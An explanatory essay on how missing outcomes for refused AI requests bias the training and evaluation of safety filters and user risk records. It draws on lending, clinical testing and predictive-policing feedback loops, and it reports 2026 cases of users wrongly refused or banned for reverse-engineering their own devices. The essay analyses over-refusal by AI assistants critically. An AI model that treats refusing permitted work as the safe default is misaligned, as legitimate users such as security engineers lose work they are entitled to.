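A lender can easily define *Y*, because a borrower either repays or does not. For an assistant, *Y* can mean at least three things: harmful content (an answer that contains something dangerous or forbidden), harmful intent (a user who wants to do damage), or harm in the world (such as a break-in that the answer made possible).

Harmful content, harmful intent and actual harm often occur separately. A security engineer who asks for a working attack on her own employer's login page is requesting harmful content, but she means no harm and none results. A misuser who splits a project into innocent-looking steps has harmful intent but may receive no harmful content. A filter mostly classifies content, while a user risk record is largely a judgement about intent. The purpose of both is to prevent actual harm.

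Intent, the answer and its consequences are also missing in different ways. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) distinguishes labels that exist for everyone but stay hidden from labels that come into being only when the decision-maker accepts. A user's intent is hidden, since it exists before the provider decides whether to answer. The answer and its consequences exist only once the assistant answers. A provider could still generate the answer privately and grade it, but it would not learn what the user would have done next.

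Even when the provider serves a request, it rarely learns whether harm followed. A bank notices a missed payment within weeks, but a provider that hands out attack code probably never learns whether anyone used it, unless the police or a victim gets in touch. For served requests, the provider usually has only a proxy label, such as a classifier's or a reviewer's verdict on the text.

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, use the term *construct gap* for the difference between the recorded outcome and the outcome one cares about. They study a child-abuse hotline where the call workers want to know whether a child is at risk, but the model that assists them predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home. A child can be at risk and need help other than removal. They also cite a health programme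 that used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy for need. Care for black patients cost less than care for equally ill white patients, so an algorithm trained on cost could rank healthier white patients ahead of sicker black ones.

A proxy makes the standard problem worse. A lender can trust the labels it has and get the missing ones by granting more loans, but a provider that serves more requests only collects more verdicts from the classifier that grades its answers. If that classifier was trained on much the same examples as the one that refuses requests, the two will tend to make the same mistakes, and the verdicts will appear to confirm that the refusals were correct.

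### What 10,000 requests can settle

Suppose that a provider receives 10,000 requests, serves 9,500 and refuses 500. It checks the served ones and finds 19 harmful. (All these numbers are invented.) If *a* is the share of refused requests that were harmful, the true share of harmful requests is

(19 + 500*a*) / 10,000.

The data place no limit on *a*, so the share of refusals that were mistaken, 1 − *a*, could be anything from 0% to 100%. The true share of harmful requests is 0.19% if every refused request was harmless and 5.19% if every one was harmful. Ten million requests in the same proportions would not narrow either range, because the range for the true share is always as wide as the share of requests refused. The German bank refused 59% of its applicants, so its records are consistent with a true default rate anywhere from 1.7% to 60.8%.

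The figure of 19 is a proxy for the number of harmful answers, because the checker can make mistakes. If it wrongly marks one harmless answer in 1,000, nine or ten of the 19 are false positives. If it misses half of the harmful answers and makes no other mistakes, there were 38. The lower end of the range would therefore be about 0.1% in the first case and about 0.4% in the second. This uncertainty is small compared with the uncertainty from the 500 refusals, but it would remain even if the provider served everybody.

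A provider can narrow the range by assuming that similar requests carry similar risks. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) sets a limit on how fast the true rate can change as cases become less alike, and uses accepted cases to bound the rate for the nearest rejected ones. In the invented example, suppose that 2% of the served requests closest to the cut-off were harmful, and that no refused request is more than eight percentage points riskier than those. Then at most 50 of the 500 refused requests were harmful, the overall share lies between 0.19% and 0.69%, and at least 90% of the refusals were mistaken.

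The conclusion depends entirely on those eight points. In a simulated loan market, the method of Valdrighi and colleagues narrowed the average range for rejected applicants from the full 0 to 1 to a width of about 0.08 over 400 rounds of retraining, but they had given it the correct limit. They acknowledge that the limit cannot be estimated from accepted cases alone when the decision-maker uses a fixed cut-off. In a further test, they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

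### If every refusal counts as harmful

A provider might label all 500 refused requests harmful and train its next filter with those labels. Of the 519 training examples labeled harmful, 96% would have that label because the old filter refused them, so the new filter would mostly learn to imitate the old one.

Suppose that only 50 of the 500 refused requests were actually harmful. Judged by the provider's own labels, a new filter that copied the old refusals exactly would catch 500 of the 519 requests labelled harmful and never stop one labelled harmless. In reality, it would catch 50 of 69 harmful requests, and nine in ten of its refusals would be mistakes. D'Amour (2025) describes the general difficulty in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*: the evaluation data come from the same decision system that one wants to improve.

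The labels can also make the next filter stricter. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 requests concerned login code. The old filter refused half of them and served the other half, and one of the served requests was found harmful. If every refusal is labelled harmful, 201 of the 400 requests appear harmful, or about 50%. A new filter that judges by topic and refuses anything above 10% would now refuse all 400. In the next round the apparent rate would be 100%, even though the people who write login code had done nothing different.

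Doctors have made the same mistake with patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. If a hospital withdraws life support because recovery looks unlikely, the patient dies, and nobody learns whether he would have woken. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* that a model trained with all such patients marked "unfavorable" largely learns when physicians withdraw life support, rather than which patients could have recovered.

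The opposite shortcut is to leave the refused cases out. Lenders call this the known good-bad approach (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021, *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*). In the login example, the provider would see one harmful request in 200 and serve all 400. That would be right if the refused half resembled the served half, but dangerous if the old filter had correctly picked out the worst requests.

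Leaving out refusals does not always make a system more lenient. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. Their example has two kinds of applicant, all of whom would repay, and nine in ten are of the first kind. The model has one adjustable number, zero or positive, and raising it increases the predicted chance of repayment for the second kind while reducing it for the first.

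With complete data, the best setting is zero, at which the lender accepts everybody. At any setting above zero, the lender rejects the first kind of applicant, sees the second kind repay, and raises the setting to its maximum. From then on it rejects 90% of its applicants, all of whom were good, and nothing it observes will show that this is a mistake. Nobody in the example changes their behaviour in response to the model.

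More elaborate corrections can fail in a similar way. *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites a 2026 study by Scarone and Baeza-Yates, which found that reject inference can raise a model's accuracy over repeated retraining while its recall (the share of real defaults it catches) collapses.

### Extrapolating from served requests

A provider can also fill in the missing labels by training a model on the accepted cases and applying it to the rejected ones, which credit researchers call *extrapolation*. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) also describes *augmentation*, which reweights the accepted cases to correct for how the lender selected them. If a provider serves one in ten requests of some kind, it can count each served request ten times.

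For either method to work, the labels must be *missing at random*, meaning that among cases with the same recorded *X*, the decision gives no further information about *Y*. This can fail, as in an example from *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024), where a lender's scorecard approves an applicant but an employee rejects him because of a court judgment against him. If the file does not record the judgment, he looks like the accepted applicants, and the model gives him their chance of repaying. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) concludes that, for algorithms in general, the data support only a range of possible results when the decision-maker saw something the data omit.

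The other condition is *overlap*, meaning that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each decision. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that selective labels usually violate it. The cases that experts find easiest to turn down never appear in the labelled data, so a model can only guess about them from other kinds of cases.

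An automated filter does better than a judge on the first condition and worse on the second. If the filter decided from *X* alone and the provider kept *X*, then nothing unrecorded influenced the decision, and the labels are missing at random. This no longer holds if a human reviewer used her own impressions, or if the provider kept a count of old flags but not the conversations behind them. But a filter with a fixed cut-off leaves no overlap. It refuses every request above the cut-off, so the provider has no served requests from the region it most needs to learn about.

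### When served cases mislead

Extrapolation can produce results that are worse than poor guesses. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studied models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors confirm a blocked artery by passing a thin tube into the heart, and they do this only for patients they are worried about. Schubert and colleagues trained three models to predict who would need an artery reopened, using data from emergency patients who had undergone this test. They measured the results by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

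The models scored between 0.740 and 0.770 on tested patients. Schubert and colleagues then applied them to 65,854 emergency visits in which the patient wasn't tested, and checked whether the patient had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The scores fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients the models rated safer tended to be in more danger.

The likely reason is that doctors used information the models lacked. A patient with a normal ECG gets the invasive test only if something else is alarming, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG is therefore associated with hidden disease. A model given only the ECG learns to treat normal readings as a bad sign, which is wrong for untested patients.

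A second experiment supports this account. Schubert and colleagues used data from a hospital in Chongqing to train a separate model for each diagnosis. The models for three types of heart attack still scored between 0.680 and 0.709 on the untested patients. The model for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it rated safest, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated most at risk.

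The untested patients had no confirmed diagnosis, so cardiac events were used as an imperfect substitute for missed disease. But a simulation with known outcomes produced the same reversal. In the simulation, weighting the tested cases by recorded inputs left the AUC unchanged at 0.378. Weighting them by their true chances of being tested, which depended on the hidden information, raised it to 0.638.

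The same could happen at an AI provider that serves some users because of facts missing from its training data. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people ask for attack code. The provider serves 300 vetted professionals, one of whom means harm, and refuses the other 700, 70 of whom mean harm. A filter trained on the wording of served requests would estimate that 0.3% of requests for attack code are harmful, though the rate among the refused users is 10%. Adding users' vetting status to the training data would remove this error, but it would also show that the provider has no served examples from unvetted users.

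### Asking experts

When outcomes are missing, experts may still have a good idea of what they would have been, so De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova propose using experts' past decisions. They train a model to predict whether an expert would accept a case. If the predicted chance is below a small threshold, 5% in their experiments, they assume that the experts all agree and are right, and use the experts' judgement as the true label. For all other cases, they use real outcomes.

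They tried this on records from the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. On the real data it made no difference to overall performance, probably because the model could rarely predict with confidence that staff would dismiss a call. They then altered the data so that staff confidently and correctly dismissed many more calls. A model trained only on investigated cases now did poorly on the dismissed ones, which could be seen only when the evaluation included them.

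The method works only if agreement among experts is a sign of knowledge. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2021) warned that experts may also agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that it is impossible to tell which from the data alone. Reviewers at an AI company might agree because they apply the same policy or have all seen the same flag. The method would be useless if the "expert" were an automated filter with a fixed cut-off, because such a filter always agrees with itself. All 500 refusals in the earlier example would go into the data as harmful.

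Experts can instead review each case whose outcome is missing. Shen and colleagues had records of 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients, and for 1,429 of them nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Three to five clinicians had read each of those files and estimated the patient's chances of recovery. Shen and colleagues trained several models, varying how much weight each gave to these estimates, and compared the results.

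A model that did not use the clinicians' estimates and one that followed them closely ranked the patients with known outcomes almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.882 and 0.884. For the patients with unknown outcomes, the first model's predictions differed from the clinicians' estimates by 41 percentage points on average, and the second's by only 5. But the second model's predicted probabilities were much less accurate for the patients with known outcomes. Its mean squared error was 0.407, compared with 0.116 for the first model and 0.25 for predicting 50% every time. Schoeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, had already found that reasonable ways of handling patients with unknown outcomes can produce very different predictions for them and still perform similarly where the outcome is known.

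A provider could similarly ask reviewers how likely each refused request was to be harmful. Shen and colleagues treat their clinicians' answers as beliefs and report them separately from real outcomes, which seems wise here too. Reviewers can judge the content of a request fairly well, but they have no special way to know what a stranger intends.

### Letting a model fill the gaps

A cheaper option is to let the model label the refused cases itself. *RMT-Net* (2022) describes a credit-scoring method that trains on approved applicants, predicts which rejected applicants would have defaulted, and adds the riskiest of them to the training data as defaulters. This helps if the predictions are right, but if they are wrong, the model trains on its own errors.

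*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) offers a more careful version based on *expectation-maximization*, a standard technique that alternates between estimating missing values and refitting a model to the estimates. The paper considers hospitals that record untested patients as healthy, the reverse of a provider that records refused requests as harmful. Its algorithm uses data on tested patients to model who is ill, and data on all patients to model who gets tested. It then gives every untested patient a probability of illness (a *pseudo-label*), refits the model, and repeats until the probabilities stabilize. The algorithm lowers this probability if doctors would normally have tested a similar patient but did not test this one.

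In the simulation that Chang and Wiens highlight, the method reached a median AUC of 0.787, slightly below the 0.815 of a model trained only on tested patients. But its performance varied much less across versions of the simulated disease, with a worst result of 0.768, compared with 0.623 for the simpler model. In a task based on 5,301 real patients, some of whom developed sepsis, it scored 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model that had every label. The tests in that task were real, but Chang and Wiens simulated which results were available to the method.

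The method assumes that recorded information explains who gets tested, so its estimates can be wrong when a doctor acts on an unrecorded hunch. As Chang and Wiens point out, it also cannot learn anything about patients who had no chance of a test, and it keeps its first guess for them. Under a fixed cut-off, every refused request is like those patients because it had no chance of being served. Even after all the rounds of fitting, the provider would have only an extrapolation from served requests.

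Lenders can sometimes learn about applicants they rejected from a credit bureau score or from how the applicants repaid a loan from another bank. AI providers have no comparable bureau.

### Comparing groups of users

Missing labels also make it hard to tell whether a filter treats some groups worse than others. Suppose a provider wants harmless security engineers to get answers as often as harmless accountants. If it checks only the users it served, it will find that 100% of the harmless ones in both professions got answers, because the check leaves out everyone it refused. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that this measure of unfairness is always zero among accepted people. They also prove that equality among accepted people does not guarantee equality in the whole population under any of the three measures they study.

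Imputed labels introduce their own error. If a provider refuses a share *r* of a group's requests, and its model overstates the rate of harm among those refusals by *e*, the estimated rate for the whole group is too high by *r* × *e*. Suppose the provider refuses 20% of engineers' requests and 2% of accountants', and the model overstates harm among the refusals by 10 percentage points for both groups. The estimates are then too high by 2 points for engineers and 0.2 points for accountants. This makes engineers look 1.8 points riskier relative to accountants than they are, even though the model's error on refused requests is the same for both groups.

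Valdrighi and colleagues built an algorithm designed to keep this error small. It imputes the missing labels, weights accepted cases so that they better represent rejected ones, and adds a penalty when the people it accepts and rejects become too dissimilar. They tested it in simulations of lending, bail and school admission based on real data about people and invented rules for how people change.

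In the lending simulation, four existing methods left a gap of 0.30 to 0.41 between two groups in how often their creditworthy members got loans. The new algorithm reduced the gap to 0.03, about as well as a method that had every label, which reached 0.05. It earned roughly a quarter less than the four existing methods. In school admission, the new algorithm left a gap of 0.12, well short of the target of 0.05, but the method that had every label also fell well short.

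The algorithm's guarantees require overlap, so it has to accept some applicants whom a stricter lender would reject. Valdrighi and colleagues also tested a version that always rejected anyone with less than a 25% chance of acceptance. It still kept the lending gap to 0.05, which suggests that the algorithm can work despite a moderate breach of the overlap condition. However, this version accepted many other doubtful applicants at random, whereas a filter with a fixed cut-off accepts none.

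## What did studies of predictive policing show about runaway loops?

Predictive policing uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Unlike a lender, which never sees whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, a police department learns more about a district it suspects, because officers who spend longer there come across more crime. If the department records those crimes and uses the records to plan its next patrols, the district can appear to get worse even though its residents behave as they always have.

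In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) distinguish *discovered incidents*, which officers observe on patrol, from *reported incidents*, which residents bring to the police, for instance by phone. More patrols produce more discovered incidents, while reports can come from anywhere in the city.

Most of the research concerns PredPol, an American company that published its algorithm. The method comes from the study of earthquakes and treats each crime as a shock that makes others nearby more likely. The predicted rate of crime in area *r* at time *t* is

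λ_r(*t*) = μ_r + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *t_i*)),

where μ_r is the area's background rate and the sum covers the earlier incidents recorded there, at times *t_i*. Each incident raises the forecast by θω, and this increase fades at the rate ω. Recorded incidents are the only input, so the formula cannot separate an area with more crime from an area with more police.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

Measuring how far police records are distorted requires an estimate of crime that the police did not produce. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) made one for Oakland, California. They combined a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, an invented set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many people used illegal drugs in each square of a map. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas, West Oakland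 and the streets around International Boulevard, had about 200 times as many drug arrests in 2010 as places outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the city's drug-crime records for every day of 2011 and noted which squares it picked for extra patrols. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal between the two groups.

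That result shows bias passing from old records into new forecasts, but it doesn't involve a loop because the simulated patrols had no effect on the data. Lum and Isaac then added a loop by increasing the number of crimes observed in each targeted square by 20% and including the extra crimes in later forecasts. The gap between the predicted rates for targeted and untargeted squares grew beyond what the original data produced. They assumed the 20% increase to show what would happen if officers found more crime where they spent more time.

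The Oakland study did not use PredPol's real predictions, according to The Markup (2021), a news site that did analyse them. PredPol also objected that it does not use drug offences or arrests as inputs. But crimes that officers find themselves may still enter the data. Police departments gave the software an automatic feed of crime reports, which included incidents reported by officers as well as by the public, according to a passage from The Markup's investigation quoted by Law360 Canada.

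### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues modelled the problem with one officer and two districts, A and B. An urn contains red balls for incidents recorded in A and black balls for those in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the district it stands for. If she discovers a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that a visit reveals crime at the district's true rate.

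Suppose the districts have equal crime, the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and every visit turns up an incident. On the first day, A has a 1/2 chance of a patrol. If the officer goes there, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so A's chance rises to 2/3. After a second visit to A, it rises to 3/4. The chance that all three patrols go to A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, and the same is true of B. The first three patrols would go to a single district in half of such cities, compared with a quarter if a fair coin decided each patrol.

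The share of patrols going to A eventually settles at a random value. If the urn starts with *n_A* red balls and *n_B* black ones, that value follows a beta distribution with parameters *n_A* and *n_B*. With one ball of each colour, every split between 0% and 100% is equally likely. A longer history makes extreme splits rarer but preserves any bias it contains. If old records show 20 incidents in A and ten in B, A will receive two-thirds of the patrols on average, however long the process runs, even though the districts are alike.

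When the crime rates differ, the outcome is no longer random. Ensign and colleagues show that the district with more crime ends up with all the patrols, even if the rates are 11% and 10%. The table shows a simplified version in which a department makes 1,000 visits a month and divides them according to what the previous month's visits found.

| Month | Visits to A | Visits to B | Incidents found in A | Incidents found in B | B's share of finds |
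|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 52.4% |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 47.6 | 57.6 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45.2 | 60.2 | 57.1% |
| 4 | 429 | 571 | 42.9 | 62.8 | 59.4% |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9.2 | 99.9 | 91.6% |

District B has 52.4% of the crime, and the department's estimate was correct after one month. But it then sent more patrols to B and counted the results as if it had visited both districts equally. As a result, the ratio of B's visits to A's grows by 10% every month, and B's share of the visits approaches 100%.

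How fast this happens depends on how soon the department stops using old records. The table assumes that it ignores everything older than a month. Leaving chance aside, an urn that keeps every ball and starts with 100 of each colour would have to grow about 72-fold before B's share reached 60%, which would take more than 350 years at one visit a day. Real forecasts do discount old data, so when Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts, they removed each ball with a 1% chance per round. Estimated drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the district with the most recorded incidents, but in simulations of 1,000 days, the urn moved towards sending all of them there.

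### Adding residents' reports

Residents' reports weaken the loop because they come from both districts wherever the officer goes. In the example with rates of 10% and 11%, if reports match the true rates and count as much as discoveries, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in the long run, rather than 100%. If discoveries count nine times as much as reports, B gets 62.4%. For the two Oakland districts, equal weights give 59.9%, compared with the correct 56.7%.

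Ensign and colleagues stress that reports reduce the runaway effect without removing it. The remaining error of one to three percentage points is a much smaller problem than one district losing all its patrols, so a steady supply of independent evidence prevents most of the damage. But this result depends on accurate reports, and in their simulations PredPol's own algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports in the data.

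### Discounting what patrols find

The table contains the information needed to correct the error. In every row, the officer finds 0.10 incidents per visit in A and 0.11 in B. A department that recorded its visits could divide the incidents found by the number of visits to recover the true rates.

Ensign and colleagues build this into the urn with a second draw. After discovering a crime, the officer draws another ball and adds one for the new incident only if the two drawn balls differ in colour. If *p* is the share of patrols going to A, the chance of adding a red ball on a given day is *p* × λ_A × (1 − *p*), and the chance of adding a black one is (1 − *p*) × λ_B × *p*. Both contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so red and black balls are added in the ratio λ_A to λ_B, whatever the urn contains.

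Suppose A receives 900 of 1,000 visits and the crime rate is 10% in both districts. Officers find 90 incidents in A and ten in B. The department can keep each incident from A with probability 0.1 and each one from B with probability 0.9, which leaves about nine from each. It can also keep all 100 and weight each by the inverse of its district's share of patrols, which survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Each incident in A then counts 1/0.9 times and each one in B ten times, so both districts total 100. Either way, the estimate for B rests on only ten incidents, so it will be noisy.

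Reports don't need this discount, because they don't depend on patrols. A department can therefore filter the discovered incidents before they reach the forecasting software, without changing the software. When Ensign and colleagues did this with PredPol's algorithm in 300 simulated years, its forecasts fluctuated around the correct shares instead of drifting away from them.

The correction fails for a district that gets no patrols, because it has no incidents to weight and so doesn't meet the overlap condition. One way to meet the condition is to assign some patrols at random. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a report on a field experiment in Pittsburgh, recommends randomising patrols among long-standing hot spots with similar predicted risk. Its stated aim is to reduce disparities between communities, but the practice would also show a department what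 patrols find in places it might otherwise skip.

### Evidence from real patrols

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, used a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in a participating division received a map with 20 boxes to patrol, each 500 feet square. Random assignment determined whether an algorithm of PredPol's type or a human analyst chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which had. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, but not arrests.

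The ethnic mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between the algorithm's days and the other days. Total arrests in each division stayed about the same or fell slightly on the algorithm's days. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled. In the Southwest division, for example, they rose from 102 to 208. But the algorithm had picked boxes with more reported crime. Arrests per reported crime were similar in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

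This is the best evidence against the claim that predictive policing must make arrests more biased, but it is weaker evidence about feedback. The study compared the algorithm with analysts, who may have had the same biases, and the two alternated by day within each division, so any distortion that built up in the crime records would have affected both. There were also few arrests inside the boxes. In Southwest, black people made up 70% of those arrested in the analysts' boxes and 76% in the algorithm's, a difference that could easily be due to chance but could also be real. Brantingham and colleagues warn that pessimism may be justified if a system uses data on arrests or on offences that officers can choose whether to pursue.

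Patrols can also prevent crime, which would lower a forecast instead of raising it. Cabrera, Cid and Veneri (2026), in *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies*, studied a programme in Uruguay using robbery reports and satellite tracking of police from 2015 to 2018. When an area joined the programme, police presence rose by 48% and robberies fell by 23%. A forecast based on those reports would gradually send officers elsewhere. In Philadelphia, marked police cars in predicted areas cut property crime by 31%, but this amounted to only three crimes over three months, according to the National Academies' workshop proceedings, *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025).

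*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) studied a large American jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019, the police added two types of burglary to the inputs, which changed the map boxes officers were assigned to patrol. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes in the background, so Jabri could see what happened in places that would otherwise have been patrolled. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes. Jabri also found suggestive evidence that patrols increased recorded traffic incidents, which officers often discover themselves. The loop can therefore weaken or reinforce itself, depending on which crimes go into the forecast.

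How much crime patrols discover probably varies a lot too. In the Pittsburgh experiment, officers made only four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols. If officers rarely find anything, their discoveries add little data that could drive a runaway loop.

None of these field studies tracks the full loop, from forecast to patrols to new data and back, for years. The recent work that comes closest is a simulation. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) used real crime records from Baltimore and let simulated patrols detect some crimes over 300 days. In half of its eight settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes. Loops appeared both with PredPol's algorithm and with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recorded crime is densest. PredPol's algorithm was usually fairer over the whole period.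 Semsar and colleagues conclude that it amplified bias faster, although one measure, the gap in average police share between black and white neighbourhoods, changed fastest under a hot-spot method in five settings. A loop amplifies whatever difference the records contain, and in some settings patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods.

### When the independent evidence is uneven

Reports can correct the urn model only if people in different places report crime equally often. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey that asked residents whether they had been victims and whether they had told the police. In Usaquén, 18% had been victims in the previous six months, the highest rate of any district, but only 13% of victims had reported the crime, the lowest rate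 of any district. In Kennedy, 13% had been victims, and 28% of them had reported the crime.

Akpinar and colleagues trained a PredPol-like model on the reported crimes and had it choose 50 hot spots a day. Usaquén received 20.4% of the hot spots it should have, and Kennedy received 126.1%. Officers discovered no crimes in this simulation, so there was no feedback loop, and discounting for patrols would not have helped.

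Akpinar and colleagues also tried dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots per district much closer to the truth, but the model often chose the wrong squares within a district. The survey gave a reporting rate for Usaquén as a whole but not for its individual streets.

People who read crime records make similar mistakes even when they know the reporting rates. González, De Martini and colleagues tested senior Colombian police officers in *Mislearning from Selected Crime Data* (2026, preliminary draft). The officers saw the number of reports from two invented neighbourhoods and the share of crimes that residents reported in each, and had to say which had more crime. An earlier version, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions* (2025), gives the example of 120 reports at a 75% reporting rate and 100 reports at 50%, which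 imply 160 and 200 crimes respectively. Officers were right 77% of the time when the raw counts pointed to the correct answer, and 41% when they had to adjust for reporting rates.

In another part of the experiment, predicting more crime in one city raised its reporting rate by 15 percentage points in the next round. When one city also started with a higher reporting rate, 37% of officers chose the same city six times in a row, even though both cities had the same crime on average. An officer who always chose correctly would do that about 3% of the time. Advice from an algorithm that adjusted for reporting rates did not solve the problem, as officers who had neglected those rates overrode it in 69% of the decisions where the adjustment mattered.

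### From districts to accounts

In 2013, Chicago's police piloted a list of people they judged most likely to be involved in gun violence. *Predictions put into practice*, an evaluation of the pilot, found that people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. One possible reason is that officers used the list to look for suspects. If arrests then raised a person's score, the score would partly result from the person already being on the list.

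A provider does something similar if it examines restricted accounts more closely and adds what it finds to the user risk record. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it rereads 5% of ordinary users' requests and 50% of restricted users', and that its reviewers wrongly flag 2% of what they reread. Out of 1,000 harmless requests, an ordinary user gets one false finding and a restricted user gets ten. The discount works here as it does for patrols. Dividing each user's findings by the share of their requests that was reread gives 1/0.05 = 20 for the ordinary user and 10/0.5 = 20 for the restricted one.

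A stricter filter is harder to correct for than extra patrols. Extra patrols reveal all of a district's crime more often, whereas a stricter filter's lower threshold mainly adds doubtful cases, which make up a different share of each user's flags. In the earlier example, the stricter filter raised a harmless user's false flags from one to eight per 100 requests. Counting each flag as one-eighth would bring her back to one. But if the same change raised a misuser's flags from ten to 30, that discount would reduce his count to 3.75, making him look much safer than he did under the normal filter.

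The provider should therefore weight each flag separately by the chance that the normal filter would have flagged the same request. If that filter has a fixed threshold, the chance is either zero or one, so the weighting is equivalent to the earlier remedy of recording only the normal filter's flags. The harmless user then returns to one flag and the misuser to ten. If the two filters differ only in their thresholds, the provider can do this by storing each request's score with its flag. If the closer monitoring uses a different model or more context, as OpenAI's does for some accounts, the provider would have to run the normal filter as well.

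The experiment with Colombian officers suggests making this correction before anyone sees the count. A reviewer who reads "eight flags" next to a warning about the strict filter may still treat the count as eight.

This discount does not help a security engineer whose work often sets off the normal filter. She is like a district where residents report everything. If the provider knows that the filter is often wrong about security engineers, it can adjust their flags as a group. But that adjustment would rest on a group average, like the reporting rates in Bogotá, so the provider still could not tell which individuals are harmless.

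The policing results are a poor guide to how far a user's record would deteriorate. A city has a fixed number of officers, so every patrol in B is one that A does not get. An automated filter can check every account, and tightening it for one user need not loosen it for another, so there is no reason to expect one account to absorb all the monitoring. The harmless user's count jumps once and then stays level unless the provider tightens the filter again. Human reviewers are scarcer, and if a company assigned their time according to last month's confirmed violations, the process would be much closer to the urn.

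Deterrence also works differently with AI assistants. A police patrol can discourage burglars and so lower the crime count that led police to send it. A restriction may likewise discourage a misuser, but a harmless user whose ordinary work triggers the filter can reduce her flags only by rewording her requests or using the assistant less for that work.

Refusals create a separate problem because they leave too few outcomes in a user's record. If the user also faces a stricter filter, her record has too many flags as well, and the discount removes only the extra flags.

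## What can wrongly restricted users do, and how often does it work?

A user with a mistaken record can appeal to the provider, prove who she is, use her legal rights or move to another company. She can also wait, which may be enough if the restriction is temporary but won't reopen a closed account.

### The reverse-engineering cases

In autumn 2026, people using Codex and Claude to *reverse engineer* their own gadgets began to report refusals, warnings and closed accounts. Reverse engineering means working out how a device or program functions by examining the finished product. A tool called Reverse Engineer Anything had made this easy by letting an AI agent read a device's built-in software. In *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, Koebler (2026) describes owners who put new operating systems on their smart TVs and revived devices that the manufacturers had abandoned. An attacker trying to break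 into the same TV might start with much the same requests.

The best-documented case involves a security researcher who posts as log4j. According to 新智元's *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report, he published a write-up of taking apart his 2025 Samsung TV, and two days later, on October 23, OpenAI closed his account for "cyber abuse". He said he had lost about $500 in credit, had only analysed his own device, and had never used OpenAI's models to hunt for vulnerabilities or write attack code. On November 3 he posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised, said it had "incorrectly deactivated" his account, and restored his access. OpenAI did not explain the error or mention reverse engineering in the email.

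OpenAI's admission in this case is clear, but it is known only from his screenshot. On October 26, the OpenAI engineer Tarun Gogineni made a broader but less formal admission on X, writing that the blocks were "mostly accidental" and resulted from "difficult decision boundaries". He added that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem. He did not say how many accounts were affected.

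The log4j case is weak evidence of how an ordinary appeal would fare. The user was well known, his complaint had spread widely, and an OpenAI employee had publicly defended reverse engineering a week before the user got his account back. A user with no following might have waited longer or received a different answer.

OpenAI has corrected mistakes much faster when it found them itself. On June 5, 2026, it announced on its status page that a fault had led it to suspend some accounts incorrectly. Pulsetic's *ChatGPT Status · History · Incident #4326* (2026), a copy of the notice, lists the incident as lasting two hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI restored the accounts and emailed the people affected. A fault that hits many accounts at once leaves a pattern that engineers can see, which is missing when a filter misjudges one researcher.

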